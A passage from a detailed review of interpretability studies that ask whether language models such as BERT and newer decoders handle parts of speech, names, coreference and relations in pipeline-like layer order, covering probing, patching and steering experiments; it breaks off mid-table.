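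But the order is not very sharp. The weights peaked between layers 5 and 9, depending on the task and the model, and the peaks for parts of speech alone span about the same range across both models and both ways of measuring. Multilingual BERT peaked earlier than BERTje for every task, across all four stages, even though the two models have the same number of layers and were tested on the same sentences.

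The evidence for where names fall in the order is weak, because accuracy on them ranged only from 97.9 to 99.1 per cent across all the layers, a difference of roughly one example in 80. Accuracy on coreference varied more, from 63.0 to 72.9 per cent.

De Vries and colleagues then looked inside a single stage. They took the part-of-speech predictions of 26 probes, one for the starting vectors and one for each layer of both models. All 26 were right about 85 per cent of the test tokens. The remaining 1,720 tokens, which at least one probe got wrong, behaved differently depending on the kind of word:

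- Determiners, pronouns and other classes that rarely gain new members improved over the first six layers and then stayed level.
- Nouns and proper nouns became recognisable early and lost a little afterwards, mainly in BERTje.
- Verbs kept improving for more layers than nouns did.
- Adjectives and adverbs reached a peak and then clearly declined.

The probes' mistakes also changed with depth. In the lower half of the network, they often mislabeled proper nouns as auxiliary verbs or pronouns, and in the upper half they more often mislabeled them as adjectives. A classical tagger gives each token its tag once and passes it on, but in these models no single layer is best for every tag. "The layer where BERT does part-of-speech tagging" is therefore an average over tags that are predicted best at different layers. De Vries and colleagues concluded that programs using BERT may do better by combining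 layers than by using the one with the best overall score.

### Models trained on a different task

*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the 12-layer versions of three models trained on the same language in different ways. BERT learns by filling in masked words. XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in a random order, so, like BERT, it learns to use context from both sides. ELECTRA learns to detect which words in a sentence a second network has replaced.

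Before comparing layers, they found a flaw in the mixing weights. A layer's contribution to the mix is its weight times its vectors, so it also depends on how long the vectors are. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, its weight must be ten times larger for it to contribute as much. XLNet's starting vectors are far shorter than those in its other layers. An earlier study had inferred from the large weight on them that XLNet relies heavily on them for coreference, but the weight may only have compensated for their length. BERT's vectors stay at about the same length throughout, so the flaw is less serious for the original study by Tenney and colleagues.

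Fayyaz and colleagues therefore used description length, which tests each layer separately. They reported it as compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without any model divided by the number needed with the hidden states:

$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{description length}}$$

for *N* labels of *K* possible kinds. In the earlier example of 100 names of four types, sending the labels without a model takes 200 bits. A layer that cuts this to 69 bits has a compression of 2.9, and one that cuts it to 91 has a compression of 2.2. The table shows the best compression that any layer of each model achieved.

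| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 15.25 | 14.13 | 16.15 |
| Entity types | 16.87 | 15.46 | 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 | 13.32 | 14.44 |
| Coreference | 4.58 | 3.97 | 5.88 |
| Relations | 3.04 | 2.97 | 3.37 |

The figures can be compared along a row but not down a column, because the tasks have different numbers of labels. ELECTRA does best on all five tasks. Its relative lead is largest on coreference and almost zero on entity types.

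In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, compression starts low, rises towards the middle layers and falls near the top. Fayyaz and colleagues located the information by calculating a centre of gravity, using compression in place of the mixing weights. The information was concentrated in lower layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in higher layers in ELECTRA than in BERT.

These centres can't be compared with those of Tenney and colleagues. Every layer, including the starting vectors (layer 0), compresses the labels to some extent, which pulls every centre towards layer 6, the middle of a 12-layer model. If compression were 10 for layers 0 to 6 and 14 for layers 7 to 12, the upper layers would be 40 per cent better, but the centre of gravity would be only 6.5. Small differences between centres can therefore reflect fairly large differences between layers.

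They attribute the shift to the fact that BERT and XLNet have to recover words of the original text at the top, where abstract information is of limited use. De Vries and colleagues had explained the falling weights in the last layers of their two models in much the same way. ELECTRA only has to detect whether each word belongs in its context, so it benefits less from discarding this information. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the three models also differ in other ways.

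When Fayyaz and colleagues trained the models further to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the centres of gravity mostly moved to lower layers, as the top layers lost linguistic information while adapting to the new task. XLNet changed a lot and ELECTRA only slightly. A statement such as "coreference is at layer 9" is therefore true of at most one model after one course of training. The order of stages could still be the same across models, but researchers have to check this for each one.

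### A decoder cannot go back

All the models discussed so far can use the words on both sides of a token. Most newer language models are decoders, which can use only the token itself and the words before it, and this affects what a layer-by-layer comparison can show.

In BERT, the probe's label for "china today" changed from a date to an organisation at layers 4 and 5, because information from "blacked out a cnn interview" had reached the hidden states of "china today". This can't happen at any depth in a decoder, because the hidden states of "today" depend only on "china" and "today". If a decoder identifies China Today as a television network, it must hold that information at a later token, such as "blacked" or "interview". The table gives, for some of the earlier examples, the first token at which a decoder could have the right answer.

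| Text | What has to be worked out | First token that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| china today blacked out a cnn interview | "china today" is an organisation | blacked |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She later worked … | "She" is Curie | She |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Warsaw is her birthplace | Warsaw |
| The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired | "it" is the chicken | tired |

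The pipeline's stages are therefore affected to different degrees. A pronoun usually follows its antecedent, so a probe that reads the pronoun's hidden states can often find the link. In the birthplace example, "born" comes before "Warsaw", so a probe that reads both names has the context it needs. Names at the start of a sentence are affected most, because most of the useful context comes after them. "Toronto" in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" is an intermediate case, because "smoked" comes before it but "playoffs" comes after.

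This can change the apparent order of the stages. Suppose that 100 names need context to get the right type. In BERT, 80 of them become solvable at layer 2 from the words before, and 20 at layer 10 from the words after. The expected layer for names is

$$\frac{80 \times 2 + 20 \times 10}{100} = 3.6$$

Suppose a decoder handles the first 80 names at the same layer as BERT, but the other 20 never become solvable at the name itself. Those 20 drop out of the average instead of counting as late, so the expected layer falls to 2. If coreference has an expected layer of 3 in both models, names come after coreference in BERT and before it in the decoder. The decoder would then match the pipeline better than BERT does, but only because its probe cannot solve the hard names.

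A lower score in a decoder is just as ambiguous. The model may have failed to identify the television network, or it may have identified it two words later. Edge probing is likely to miss a later identification because it reads only the hidden states inside the given spans. Testing for a correction in a decoder would mean probing each later token for information about the earlier name. Even then, the wrong reading would remain available, because later tokens can still draw on hidden states that look like a date. In BERT, the hidden states of "china today" at higher layers replace the early guess.

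One way around the problem is to give the model the text twice and examine only the hidden states of the second copy. The second "china today" comes after the first "blacked out a cnn interview", so its hidden states can reflect those words. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) did this for their decoders in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. Repeating the text makes all the words available but changes the task, because the model can now look things up in the first copy. It may find an answer there at a different layer from the one where it would work out the answer from a single reading.

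The top layers also differ, because BERT's have to predict a word at the same position, while a decoder's have to predict the next one. When information about the current word fades near the top of a decoder, the reason may simply be that those layers are used to predict the next word.

### Twenty-five models and two sets of claims

The broadest survey of newer models is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), whose contents differ between versions. In the October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models on eight English tasks and reported that the pipeline order persists. Early layers captured parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers entity types and semantic roles, and later layers coreference and relations. They reported this order for BERT and for two families of recent open models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

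If this is right, it is the most direct evidence that the order extends to newer models, because the tasks include all three stages of information extraction. It also places relations among the last tasks, whereas the original study by Tenney and colleagues found no clear position for them. But a division into early, middle and late is too coarse to show whether names come before semantic roles, and the doubts about context length and the choice of measure in BERT apply here too. Most of the models are decoders, so the direction of reading could also have contributed to the order.

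Li and Subramani (2026) presented the peer-reviewed version at the ACL conference in July 2026, under the main title *Model Internal Sleuthing*. Its abstract still covers 25 models but only two properties, in six languages: lexical identity, or which dictionary word a token is a form of, and inflection, such as past tense or plural. "Walked" shares its lexical identity with "walk" and its inflection with "jumped". The abstract contains no claim about names, coreference, relations or the pipeline order. Any evidence from this research that newer models follow the pipeline would therefore have to come from the eight-task preprint, and the ACL paper can be cited only for the two word-level properties.

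A 2025 version that covers the same two properties describes experiments on 25 models. Twenty-one are decoders, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and none of the 25 has more than 8 billion parameters. The languages are English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Li and Subramani trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each layer. For inflection, they also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

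The linear classifier identified the dictionary word with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy in the first layers, but its accuracy fell steadily in later layers. It fell from 90 to 30 per cent in DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, from 95 to 25 per cent in the Turkish models, and only to between 60 and 80 per cent in the Russian ones. The small neural network's accuracy fell less, so the later layers still contained some information about the word that a linear classifier can't extract.

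Accuracy on inflection hardly changed with depth. It stayed between 90 and 100 per cent at every layer for nearly all the models and languages, and between 85 and 92 per cent for Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes. The neural network did no better than the linear classifier. Only the random forest's accuracy declined towards the top layers, and it was lower throughout.

These results are hard to place in a pipeline. Inflection is close to part-of-speech tagging and is readable early, as the pipeline order predicts. But its curve is flat, so it has no peak to place in the order, and much of the information is visible in the word itself, since "walked" looks like a past tense before the model has processed any context. The fall in lexical identity looks more like gradual loss than a stage, though it supports the suspicion, raised by control tasks, that probes on lower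 layers rely more on memorised words. In the random-label controls, Li and Subramani's classifiers for dictionary words depended heavily on memorisation, while those for inflection did not.

The ACL version adds a warning that a flat curve of probe scores doesn't mean the information is equally easy to manipulate at every layer. In some models, one or two dimensions account for nearly all the variation in the middle layers' hidden states. When Li and Subramani tried to steer the models by changing hidden states in these layers, they had less effect, although the probes there were still highly accurate.

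### Grammar and meaning in a very large model

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, mainly by comparing sentences with each other instead of training probes. Each of about 2,000 English sentences had a paraphrase and a "syntax twin", which had the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" had the twin "We can barely see the stars" and the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care".

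To compare the originals with their twins at a given layer, Acevedo and colleagues took each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and checked how near the corresponding twins were to each other. They did the same in the other direction. The score is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\, r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of sentences, and $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of sentence *j* among the neighbours of sentence *i* in set *A*. The nearest neighbour has rank 1. If the two sets are unrelated, an average neighbour ranks about halfway down the list and the score is 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the score is almost 1.

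Similarity between twins was above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors of the last six tokens were joined end to end. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. The smaller Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b gave similar results, except that in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases became high earlier and then dipped.

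Acevedo and colleagues say this partly agrees with the pipeline, because grammar is recognisable before meaning. But grammar remains recognisable through the whole network, which fits the suggestion by Niu and colleagues that different kinds of information are processed in parallel.

The shapes of the two curves may also be partly due to how the pairs differ. Twins have the same kinds of words in the same positions, and a probe can usually predict a word's part of speech from BERT's starting vectors alone. Twins can therefore be highly similar at the bottom of the network with little processing. Paraphrases differ in word order and often in vocabulary, so they would start far apart even in a network that computed grammar and meaning at the same depth.

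A second experiment is more informative because it removes one kind of information and looks at the other. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence leaves a vector that mostly reflects their shared grammar. The average over translations of one sentence into six languages mostly reflects its meaning. Acevedo and colleagues removed from each sentence vector *X* the part that points in the direction of such an average *S*:

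$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the part-of-speech sequence, and how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences most similar to it. The table gives the best result from any layer, in per cent.

| Removed | Part-of-speech sequence identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
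| Grammar | 10 | 90 |

Removing the average of another sentence's grammar or meaning changed these scores by at most four points. In this test, the two kinds of information are largely separable, and removing the grammar makes paraphrases slightly easier to find. But on the neighbour-based score, removing grammar clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, while removing meaning left the similarity between twins almost unchanged. Acevedo and colleagues think that meaning depends partly on grammatical information, such as which noun comes before the verb. A pipeline would predict this dependence, but the paraphrase test counts against it. They also did not change anything while the model was generating text, so neither result shows that the model needs the grammar to work out the meaning.

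The only classical stage in the study is part-of-speech tagging. Acevedo and colleagues point out that a sentence about eating a mango with a spoon can have the same sequence of parts of speech as one about liking the twist in the plot, although a parser would attach "with a spoon" to the verb and "in the plot" to "twist". The sentences have at most ten words and no labels for names, mentions or relations, so the data provide no evidence about information extraction.

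### Words that behave like magnets

Liu and colleagues also wanted to avoid trained probes. One of them, Gerald Penn, had co-written the critique of the pipeline claim with Niu, and they present their method as a way around such criticism. The method uses the lengths of the hidden states as well as their directions.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction. A token is a magnet at a given layer if a straight line accurately predicts the lengths of the text's hidden states from their cosines with that token's hidden state. The magnet is repelling if vectors that point its way tend to be short, and attracting if they tend to be long. Its strength is *R*², the share of the variation in length that the line explains, with a minus sign for repelling magnets. The names are a metaphor for a correlation, since nothing in the calculation shows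 that one token shortens or lengthens the others.

Liu and colleagues applied this to BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B, using 100 English paragraphs of about 200 words each. In the early layers of all five models, repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a content word reached 0.8. This correlation weakened in the middle layers, where many magnets switched between repelling and attracting.

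They interpret this as the model processing syntax in early layers and meaning in later ones. The claim about syntax has some support, because the early magnets separate function words from content words, and function words carry much of a sentence's grammar. But a model can distinguish "the" from "dog" by the word alone, so this separation need not reflect any analysis of the sentence. In higher layers the separation disappears, but that doesn't show that meaning has replaced it.

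For BERT they also tested what the magnets contribute. They trained one copy to tag parts of speech and another to classify texts as positive or negative. Then they set the vectors of strong magnets to zero at one layer, choosing repelling magnets in the lower layers and attracting magnets in the upper layers, and compared this with removing the same number of random tokens. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

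| Layer | Sentiment, random tokens removed | Sentiment, magnets removed | Parts of speech, random tokens removed | Parts of speech, magnets removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 76.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 12 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 90.2 |

The contrast is clearest at layer 2, where removing magnets lowers tagging accuracy by 67 points more than removing random tokens does, but lowers sentiment accuracy by only three points more. The damage is less selective at layer 1, where sentiment accuracy falls from 94.9 per cent to 61.1. Guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right, so the model has lost most of its ability on this task too.

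The results for tagging in the upper layers are harder to interpret. Removing magnets and removing random tokens give exactly the same accuracy, 94.9 per cent, at layers 10 and 11, possibly because the tagging model had hardly any strong attracting magnets there to remove. This accuracy is also higher than the 91.5 per cent that Liu and colleagues report for the undamaged tagger, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. The drop in sentiment accuracy at layers 11 and 12 is better evidence, though it comes from a model whose top layers were trained to produce a sentiment label.

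A third copy of BERT was trained to mark the answer to a question in a passage. The answer's tokens became much more repelling than the rest from layer 9 onwards, with no significant difference in layers 1 to 8. Again, this describes how the top layers of a specially trained model prepare its output.

Liu and colleagues did not run these removal experiments on the decoders, where repeating the input text makes them difficult. Like Acevedo and colleagues, they tested only one classical stage, part-of-speech tagging, since their other tasks, sentiment and question answering, were never part of the pipeline. The eight-task preprint is therefore still the main evidence among these studies for the order of names, coreference and relations in newer models.

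## How do language models identify names and link references to them?

A probe can show at which layer a result becomes readable, but not how the model got it. To find that out, researchers look inside the layers and change what they find there. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The parallel weighted sums in the attention part come from separate attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. (They have nothing to do with the head of a word in a parse tree.)

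### Joining the pieces of a name

Most names consist of several tokens, so a model has to combine the tokens before it can treat "University of Paris" as one thing. Researchers know more about how models put the pieces of a single split word back together, which is called detokenisation.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied this mainly in Llama2-7B, a decoder with 32 layers. In a decoder, only the last token of a word can reflect all the others, so they prompted the model to repeat a word twice and put the last token's hidden state where the word should be. If the model writes out the whole word, that vector must have identified it. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, this worked for 64 per cent of words with several tokens. For 22.6 per cent, it didn't work with any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words are missing from the model's "inner lexicon",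 but the prompt might also fail to bring out a word that the vector does identify.

They also tested whether the model distinguishes real words from nonsense made of shuffled pieces. A simple classifier that compares each vector with its nearest neighbours was right 89 per cent of the time when given the vector for the last piece at layer 13. It was right only 61 per cent of the time when given the vector for the second-to-last piece, even though that piece also follows pieces it often occurs with. The model therefore seems to register that a word is complete, and not just that its pieces often occur together.

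Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which parts of the model do this. They used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy a vector from the first run into the second and let the second run finish. Their inputs were words that are normally a single token, split in two so that the intact word could serve as a reference. They measured success as the cosine similarity, near the top of the network, between the vectors of the last piece and the intact word. "Poor" split into "po" and "or" scored 0.91, but "error" split into "err" and "or" scored only 0.48.

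Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring that information to the last position. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the second layer's attention at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. The final vector then moved towards "poor". For each pair they calculated how much of the gap the patch closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{target}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{target}}}$$

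Here *s* is the similarity to the word from the first run ("poor"). It averaged about 0.95 in the source runs and 0.43 in the unpatched target runs. The patch closed 53 per cent of the gap, raising *s* from 0.43 to about 0.71. Patching any earlier component had no effect.

Other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", share their first piece ("fo") and differ in the last. For these pairs, the attention patch closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward network closed 53 per cent. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and feed-forward networks had these same roles in twelve models. The whole process takes between one and five layers or between five and ten, depending on how a model encodes the positions of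 tokens.

The two groups disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves the word from memory, because for 85 per cent of words its output pointed to the full word before the hidden state did. Busigin and Pinter scaled the network's output up and down, saw the similarity change smoothly and concluded that nothing is looked up in an all-or-nothing way. But scaling the output would have a smooth effect even if the network had retrieved a single stored entry, so this experiment can't show which group is right. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word, which narrows the disagreement.

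These findings may not apply to names of several words. When Busigin and Pinter tried the attention patch on phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed only 6 per cent of the gap, compared with 51 per cent for split words on the same measure. A name such as "University of Paris" could behave like either.

The limited evidence suggests that models process names much as they process split words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which models built a representation of "Beats Music" from its separate tokens in the early layers. Kaplan and colleagues cite another study, by Feucht and others, in which models "forget" the earlier tokens of a multi-word name, as they do with those of a split word. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found by patching that early attention heads in Gemma 2, a family of decoders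 from Google, merge a name into its last token. These results are less precise than those for words because a name like "University of Paris" has no single-token version to compare it with.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues mainly studied what else the last token of a name holds. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and it is active on a token if the sum for that token includes it.

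They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the rest. For each feature they then calculated

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where *f* is the share of names in each group on whose last token the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones scores 0.85. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find general features, they ranked them by their worst score on any of the four types.

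The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then stayed level. The top "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, but changing a single letter or number, as in "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*, activates the top "unknown" feature instead.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the group added a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the hidden states:

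$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

They asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities, which it sometimes declines to answer. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly every time, for all four types. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a fictitious player, Wilson Brown. Steering had a similar but weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

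The push was very large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and the group applied it to the tokens that end the question as well as to the name. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model normally relies on this feature at the name. Another experiment gives better evidence of normal use. When the group altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer far less often.

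They also steered only the last token of the name and looked at attention in higher layers. Adding the "unknown" direction made the heads that pass on facts about an entity attend less to its name, even if the entity was known, while adding the "known" direction made them attend more. The middle layers' representation of a name thus affects how much later layers use that name.

In the classical pipeline, the nearest equivalent to these features is looking a name up in a gazetteer. The features separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and are the same for a person and a city. Named entity recognition differs because it labels "Wilson Brown" as a person whether or not anyone has heard of him. The ranking favoured features that ignore type, so we should expect the top ones to ignore it.

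### Finding names as well as typing them

Edge probing gives the probe the correct spans, so its scores for entity types leave open whether hidden states also show where names begin and end. Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, tested this with EMBER, a system that extracts names from a decoder while the decoder itself stays frozen:

1. One probe reads every token's hidden state at a single layer and predicts an entity type or "no name".
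2. A second probe decides which stretches of text are names. It reads the attention weights, in all heads and layers, between the first token of a possible name and the token just after it.
3. If both probes indicate a name, the whole span gets the type predicted for its last token.

Steps 2 and 3 both account for a decoder's lack of access to later tokens. The text up to "York" doesn't show whether the name will continue with "Film Festival", so the second probe runs one token later. "New York" on its own looks like a city, so only the last token of "New York Film Festival" can have the right type. For the same reason, EMBER labels "Harry Potter" as a person in "Harry Potter is a book title" and labels it correctly only when the name appears again.

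The table shows what finding the spans costs. It gives F1 scores for GPT-2 XL, an older decoder with 48 layers.

| Dataset | Kind of names | Typing only, correct spans given | Finding and typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 | News | 95.5 | 90.5 |
| OntoNotes | Several genres | 92.7 | 79.4 |
| WNUT 2017 | New and emerging names | 61.1 | 35.4 |
| BC5CDR | Chemicals and diseases | 98.9 | 75.1 |

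On the final test sets, EMBER's full scores were 85.1 for CoNLL and 79.3 for OntoNotes, compared with 94.6 and 91.9 for the best systems that adapt the whole model to the task. Having to find the spans lowers the score by between five and about 26 points. For chemicals and diseases, the typing is almost perfect, and nearly all the errors come from finding the spans. A score for entity types with the spans given can therefore be far higher than the same vectors would achieve on raw text.

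Some of EMBER's limits may come from its probes rather than the models. GPT-2 XL did better than models with four times as many parameters, probably because its 1,200 attention heads give the span probe more input values. When Popovič and Färber applied the probes to text that GPT-2 XL had written, recall fell by 14 points, and only retraining the span probe on such text fixed this. The best probes also had a hidden layer of 4,096 units, four times the size of the probe that Hewitt and Liang found good at memorising random tags, so EMBER's probes may have learned some names themselves.

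ToMMeR, which Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) describe in *ToMMeR*, is a much smaller probe that looks only for spans and reads just one early layer. For tokens *i* and *j* with hidden states $z_i$ and $z_j$, it calculates a matching score from two learned matrices:

$$m_{ij} = \cos(W_Q z_i,\; W_K z_j)$$

It combines the scores within a possible span with a number for the span's last token and one for the token after that. It has fewer than 300,000 parameters. Morand and colleagues trained it on texts that GPT-3.5 had annotated, then applied it to 13 datasets of names without further training. With Llama-3.2-1B, it found 92.6 per cent of the annotated names, but only 23.2 per cent of the spans it returned were in the annotations, so F1 was 37.1.

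Precision is low partly because the datasets label only certain types of name. GPT-4.1-mini accepted about 92 per cent of a sample of the spans as entities, and a correction based on human judgements lowered this to about 89 per cent. But the definition of an entity was broad enough to include concepts such as "oxidation process" as well as names, and on biomedical text people and the language model often disagreed about what qualified. ToMMeR is therefore good at finding things that a text might be about, which is easier than finding exactly the names that a given scheme labels.

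For ordinary named entity recognition, Morand and colleagues trained ToMMeR further on each dataset and added a classifier for the types. F1 was 84.8 to 87.3 on CoNLL and 80.0 to 85.4 on OntoNotes, depending on the underlying model. With BERT-base it was 85.0 and 82.1. In edge probing, where annotators supplied the spans, BERT-large scored 96.5 on OntoNotes, 14 points higher than ToMMeR with BERT-base. This gap isn't due only to finding the spans, because the models and probes also differ, but it is close to the 13-point loss in EMBER's results for the same dataset.

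Morand and colleagues also trained a separate ToMMeR on each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Performance was nearly at its best after the first layer, stayed level, and dropped at the last. In EMBER, the best layers for identifying a name's type were the 30th to 36th of 48 in GPT-2 XL and the 12th to 16th of 28 in GPT-J. This suggests that a name's boundaries become readable well before its type, as one would expect if models assemble names in early layers. But these studies did not measure both in the same model, and a high score after one layer may depend a good deal on capital letters and the words themselves.

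Morand and colleagues also found that the spans ToMMeR identified in different decoders overlapped by more than 75 per cent, which they interpret as a shared notion of "entity". I am less convinced by this, because they trained every version of the probe on the same GPT-3.5 annotations, and a good part of the agreement could come from those.

ToMMeR also found only 42 per cent of the mentions in ACE, whose annotators marked pronouns as well as names and counted words like "the" as part of a mention. ToMMeR's training data included no pronouns. In the Curie text, it would probably find the name "Marie Curie" but miss "She", a mention that coreference resolution needs.

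### An attention head that links mentions

The best-known evidence on how a transformer links references comes from Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They examined all 144 attention heads of BERT-base, 12 in each of its 12 layers, without training anything. For a mention such as "the young physicist", they took the main word, "physicist", and found the other word it attended to most in each head. They counted the head as correct if that word was the main word of an earlier mention of the same entity. The texts came from a standard coreference dataset and were cut to 128 tokens.

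The best head was in layer 5. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with three simple methods.

| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| BERT's best head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Four hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |

A neural coreference system of the time scored about 83, though on full documents. The head's advantage over matching words is smallest for names, where "Curie" often matches an earlier "Curie", and largest for descriptions such as "the physicist". Clark and colleagues think the head may be able to match synonyms.

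For pronouns, a link can count as correct without identifying the person, because one "she" can refer back to another. This must be largely why looking for an earlier mention with the same main word is right for 47 per cent of pronouns. To identify the person, a model has to follow the chain back to a name. On pronouns, the attention head does worse than the four rules, which match number, gender and person.

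The test is closer to true coreference than anything else in this section, but it covers only part of the task. It starts only from mentions that annotators marked and that have an antecedent. A full system must also recognise that "Marie Curie" in the first sentence has no antecedent. BERT may be able to signal this, because Clark and colleagues noticed that heads often attend to a special separator token when their usual function doesn't apply. This would work like the "no antecedent" option in Lee and colleagues' system, but Clark and colleagues suggested it for heads in general and didn't test it for coreference.

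They also didn't alter the coreference head, so the result shows where its attention goes but not that BERT depends on it. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a similar result for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BERT's attention favours the correct antecedent of these pronouns, although it doesn't always follow the linguistic effects known from natural language.

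The position of this head doesn't fit the pipeline order very well. Clark and colleagues also looked for heads that connect grammatically related words, and several of the best are in higher layers. One in layer 8 connects direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, and one in layer 9 connects prepositions to their objects with 76.3 per cent. Always choosing the word at a fixed distance gets 40.0 and 34.6 per cent. Other grammatical heads are in layer 4, so there are grammatical heads both below and above the coreference head. BERT can start linking mentions before it has finished parsing, and can evidently find about two thirds of the links less than halfway up. However, each of these is only the best head for its task, and the harder links may well depend on higher layers.

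### Binding things to their properties

Researchers have used interventions to study a related problem in decoders. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model has to track which colour belongs to which shape. The word "square" doesn't imply "green", so the model has to get the connection from the text.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models solve this with "binding ID vectors". The model adds one vector to the internal representations of "green" and "square" and a different one to those of "blue" and "circle". The vectors work like matching tags, so the model can find the colour of the square by looking for the colour with the same tag. If this is right, swapping the two colours' tags inside the network should make the model answer "blue", even though the text is unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt based their account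 on interventions of this general kind, changing the model's activations and observing the effect. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families. The tags are points in a continuous space rather than items from a fixed list, and the closer two tags are, the harder it is for the model to distinguish them.

The idea also influenced ToMMeR. Morand and colleagues supposed that the tokens of one name might carry a similar signal marking them as belonging together, so their probe compares pairs of tokens. The probe's success is compatible with this but doesn't demonstrate it, since a probe can find matching tokens in other ways.

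Entity tracking goes beyond binding, because a model has to follow what a text states about several entities and retrieve it later. In a typical example, a text describes objects in labelled boxes, and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box B contains the". *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identifies a circuit for entity tracking in Llama-7B, a group of attention heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. It then tests whether the same heads do this in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, all of which are better at the task, by measuring how much of each model's performance the circuit can reproduce by itself.

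In one of them, Vicuna-7B, the original circuit accounts for roughly all of the performance. The other two, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, contain the same circuit but need additional components to reach their full performance. Further training therefore improved an existing mechanism rather than replacing it. In the encoders that Fayyaz and colleagues trained further, however, the layers at which linguistic information was most readable mostly moved down. This doesn't conflict with the circuit results, because a probe could find information at other layers even if the heads that use it stayed the same.

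Binding and tracking differ from coreference resolution. In binding and tracking tasks, the question repeats the name of the thing it is about, so the model can match "square" with "square" or "Box B" with "Box B" and retrieve the associated information. In the Curie text, the model has to determine that "She" is Marie Curie, which it can't do by matching words, before it can connect her with the University of Paris. Binding is closer to relation extraction, since it connects two different things, such as a shape and its colour. A model may well need binding, tracking and coreference resolution to answer a question about where Curie worked, but a study of one isn't evidence for another.

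### Is a name typed before references to it are linked?

The classical pipelines in the comparison all resolve coreference after identifying names. Researchers have used probes to measure both in several language models. In BERT-large, entity types became readable mostly in early layers and coreference in late layers, but that order depended on the measure and on how far apart the mentions were.

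The studies of mechanisms don't settle it, because none of them traces both steps in one model. The evidence comes from different places:

| What the study located | Model | Where |
|---|---|---|
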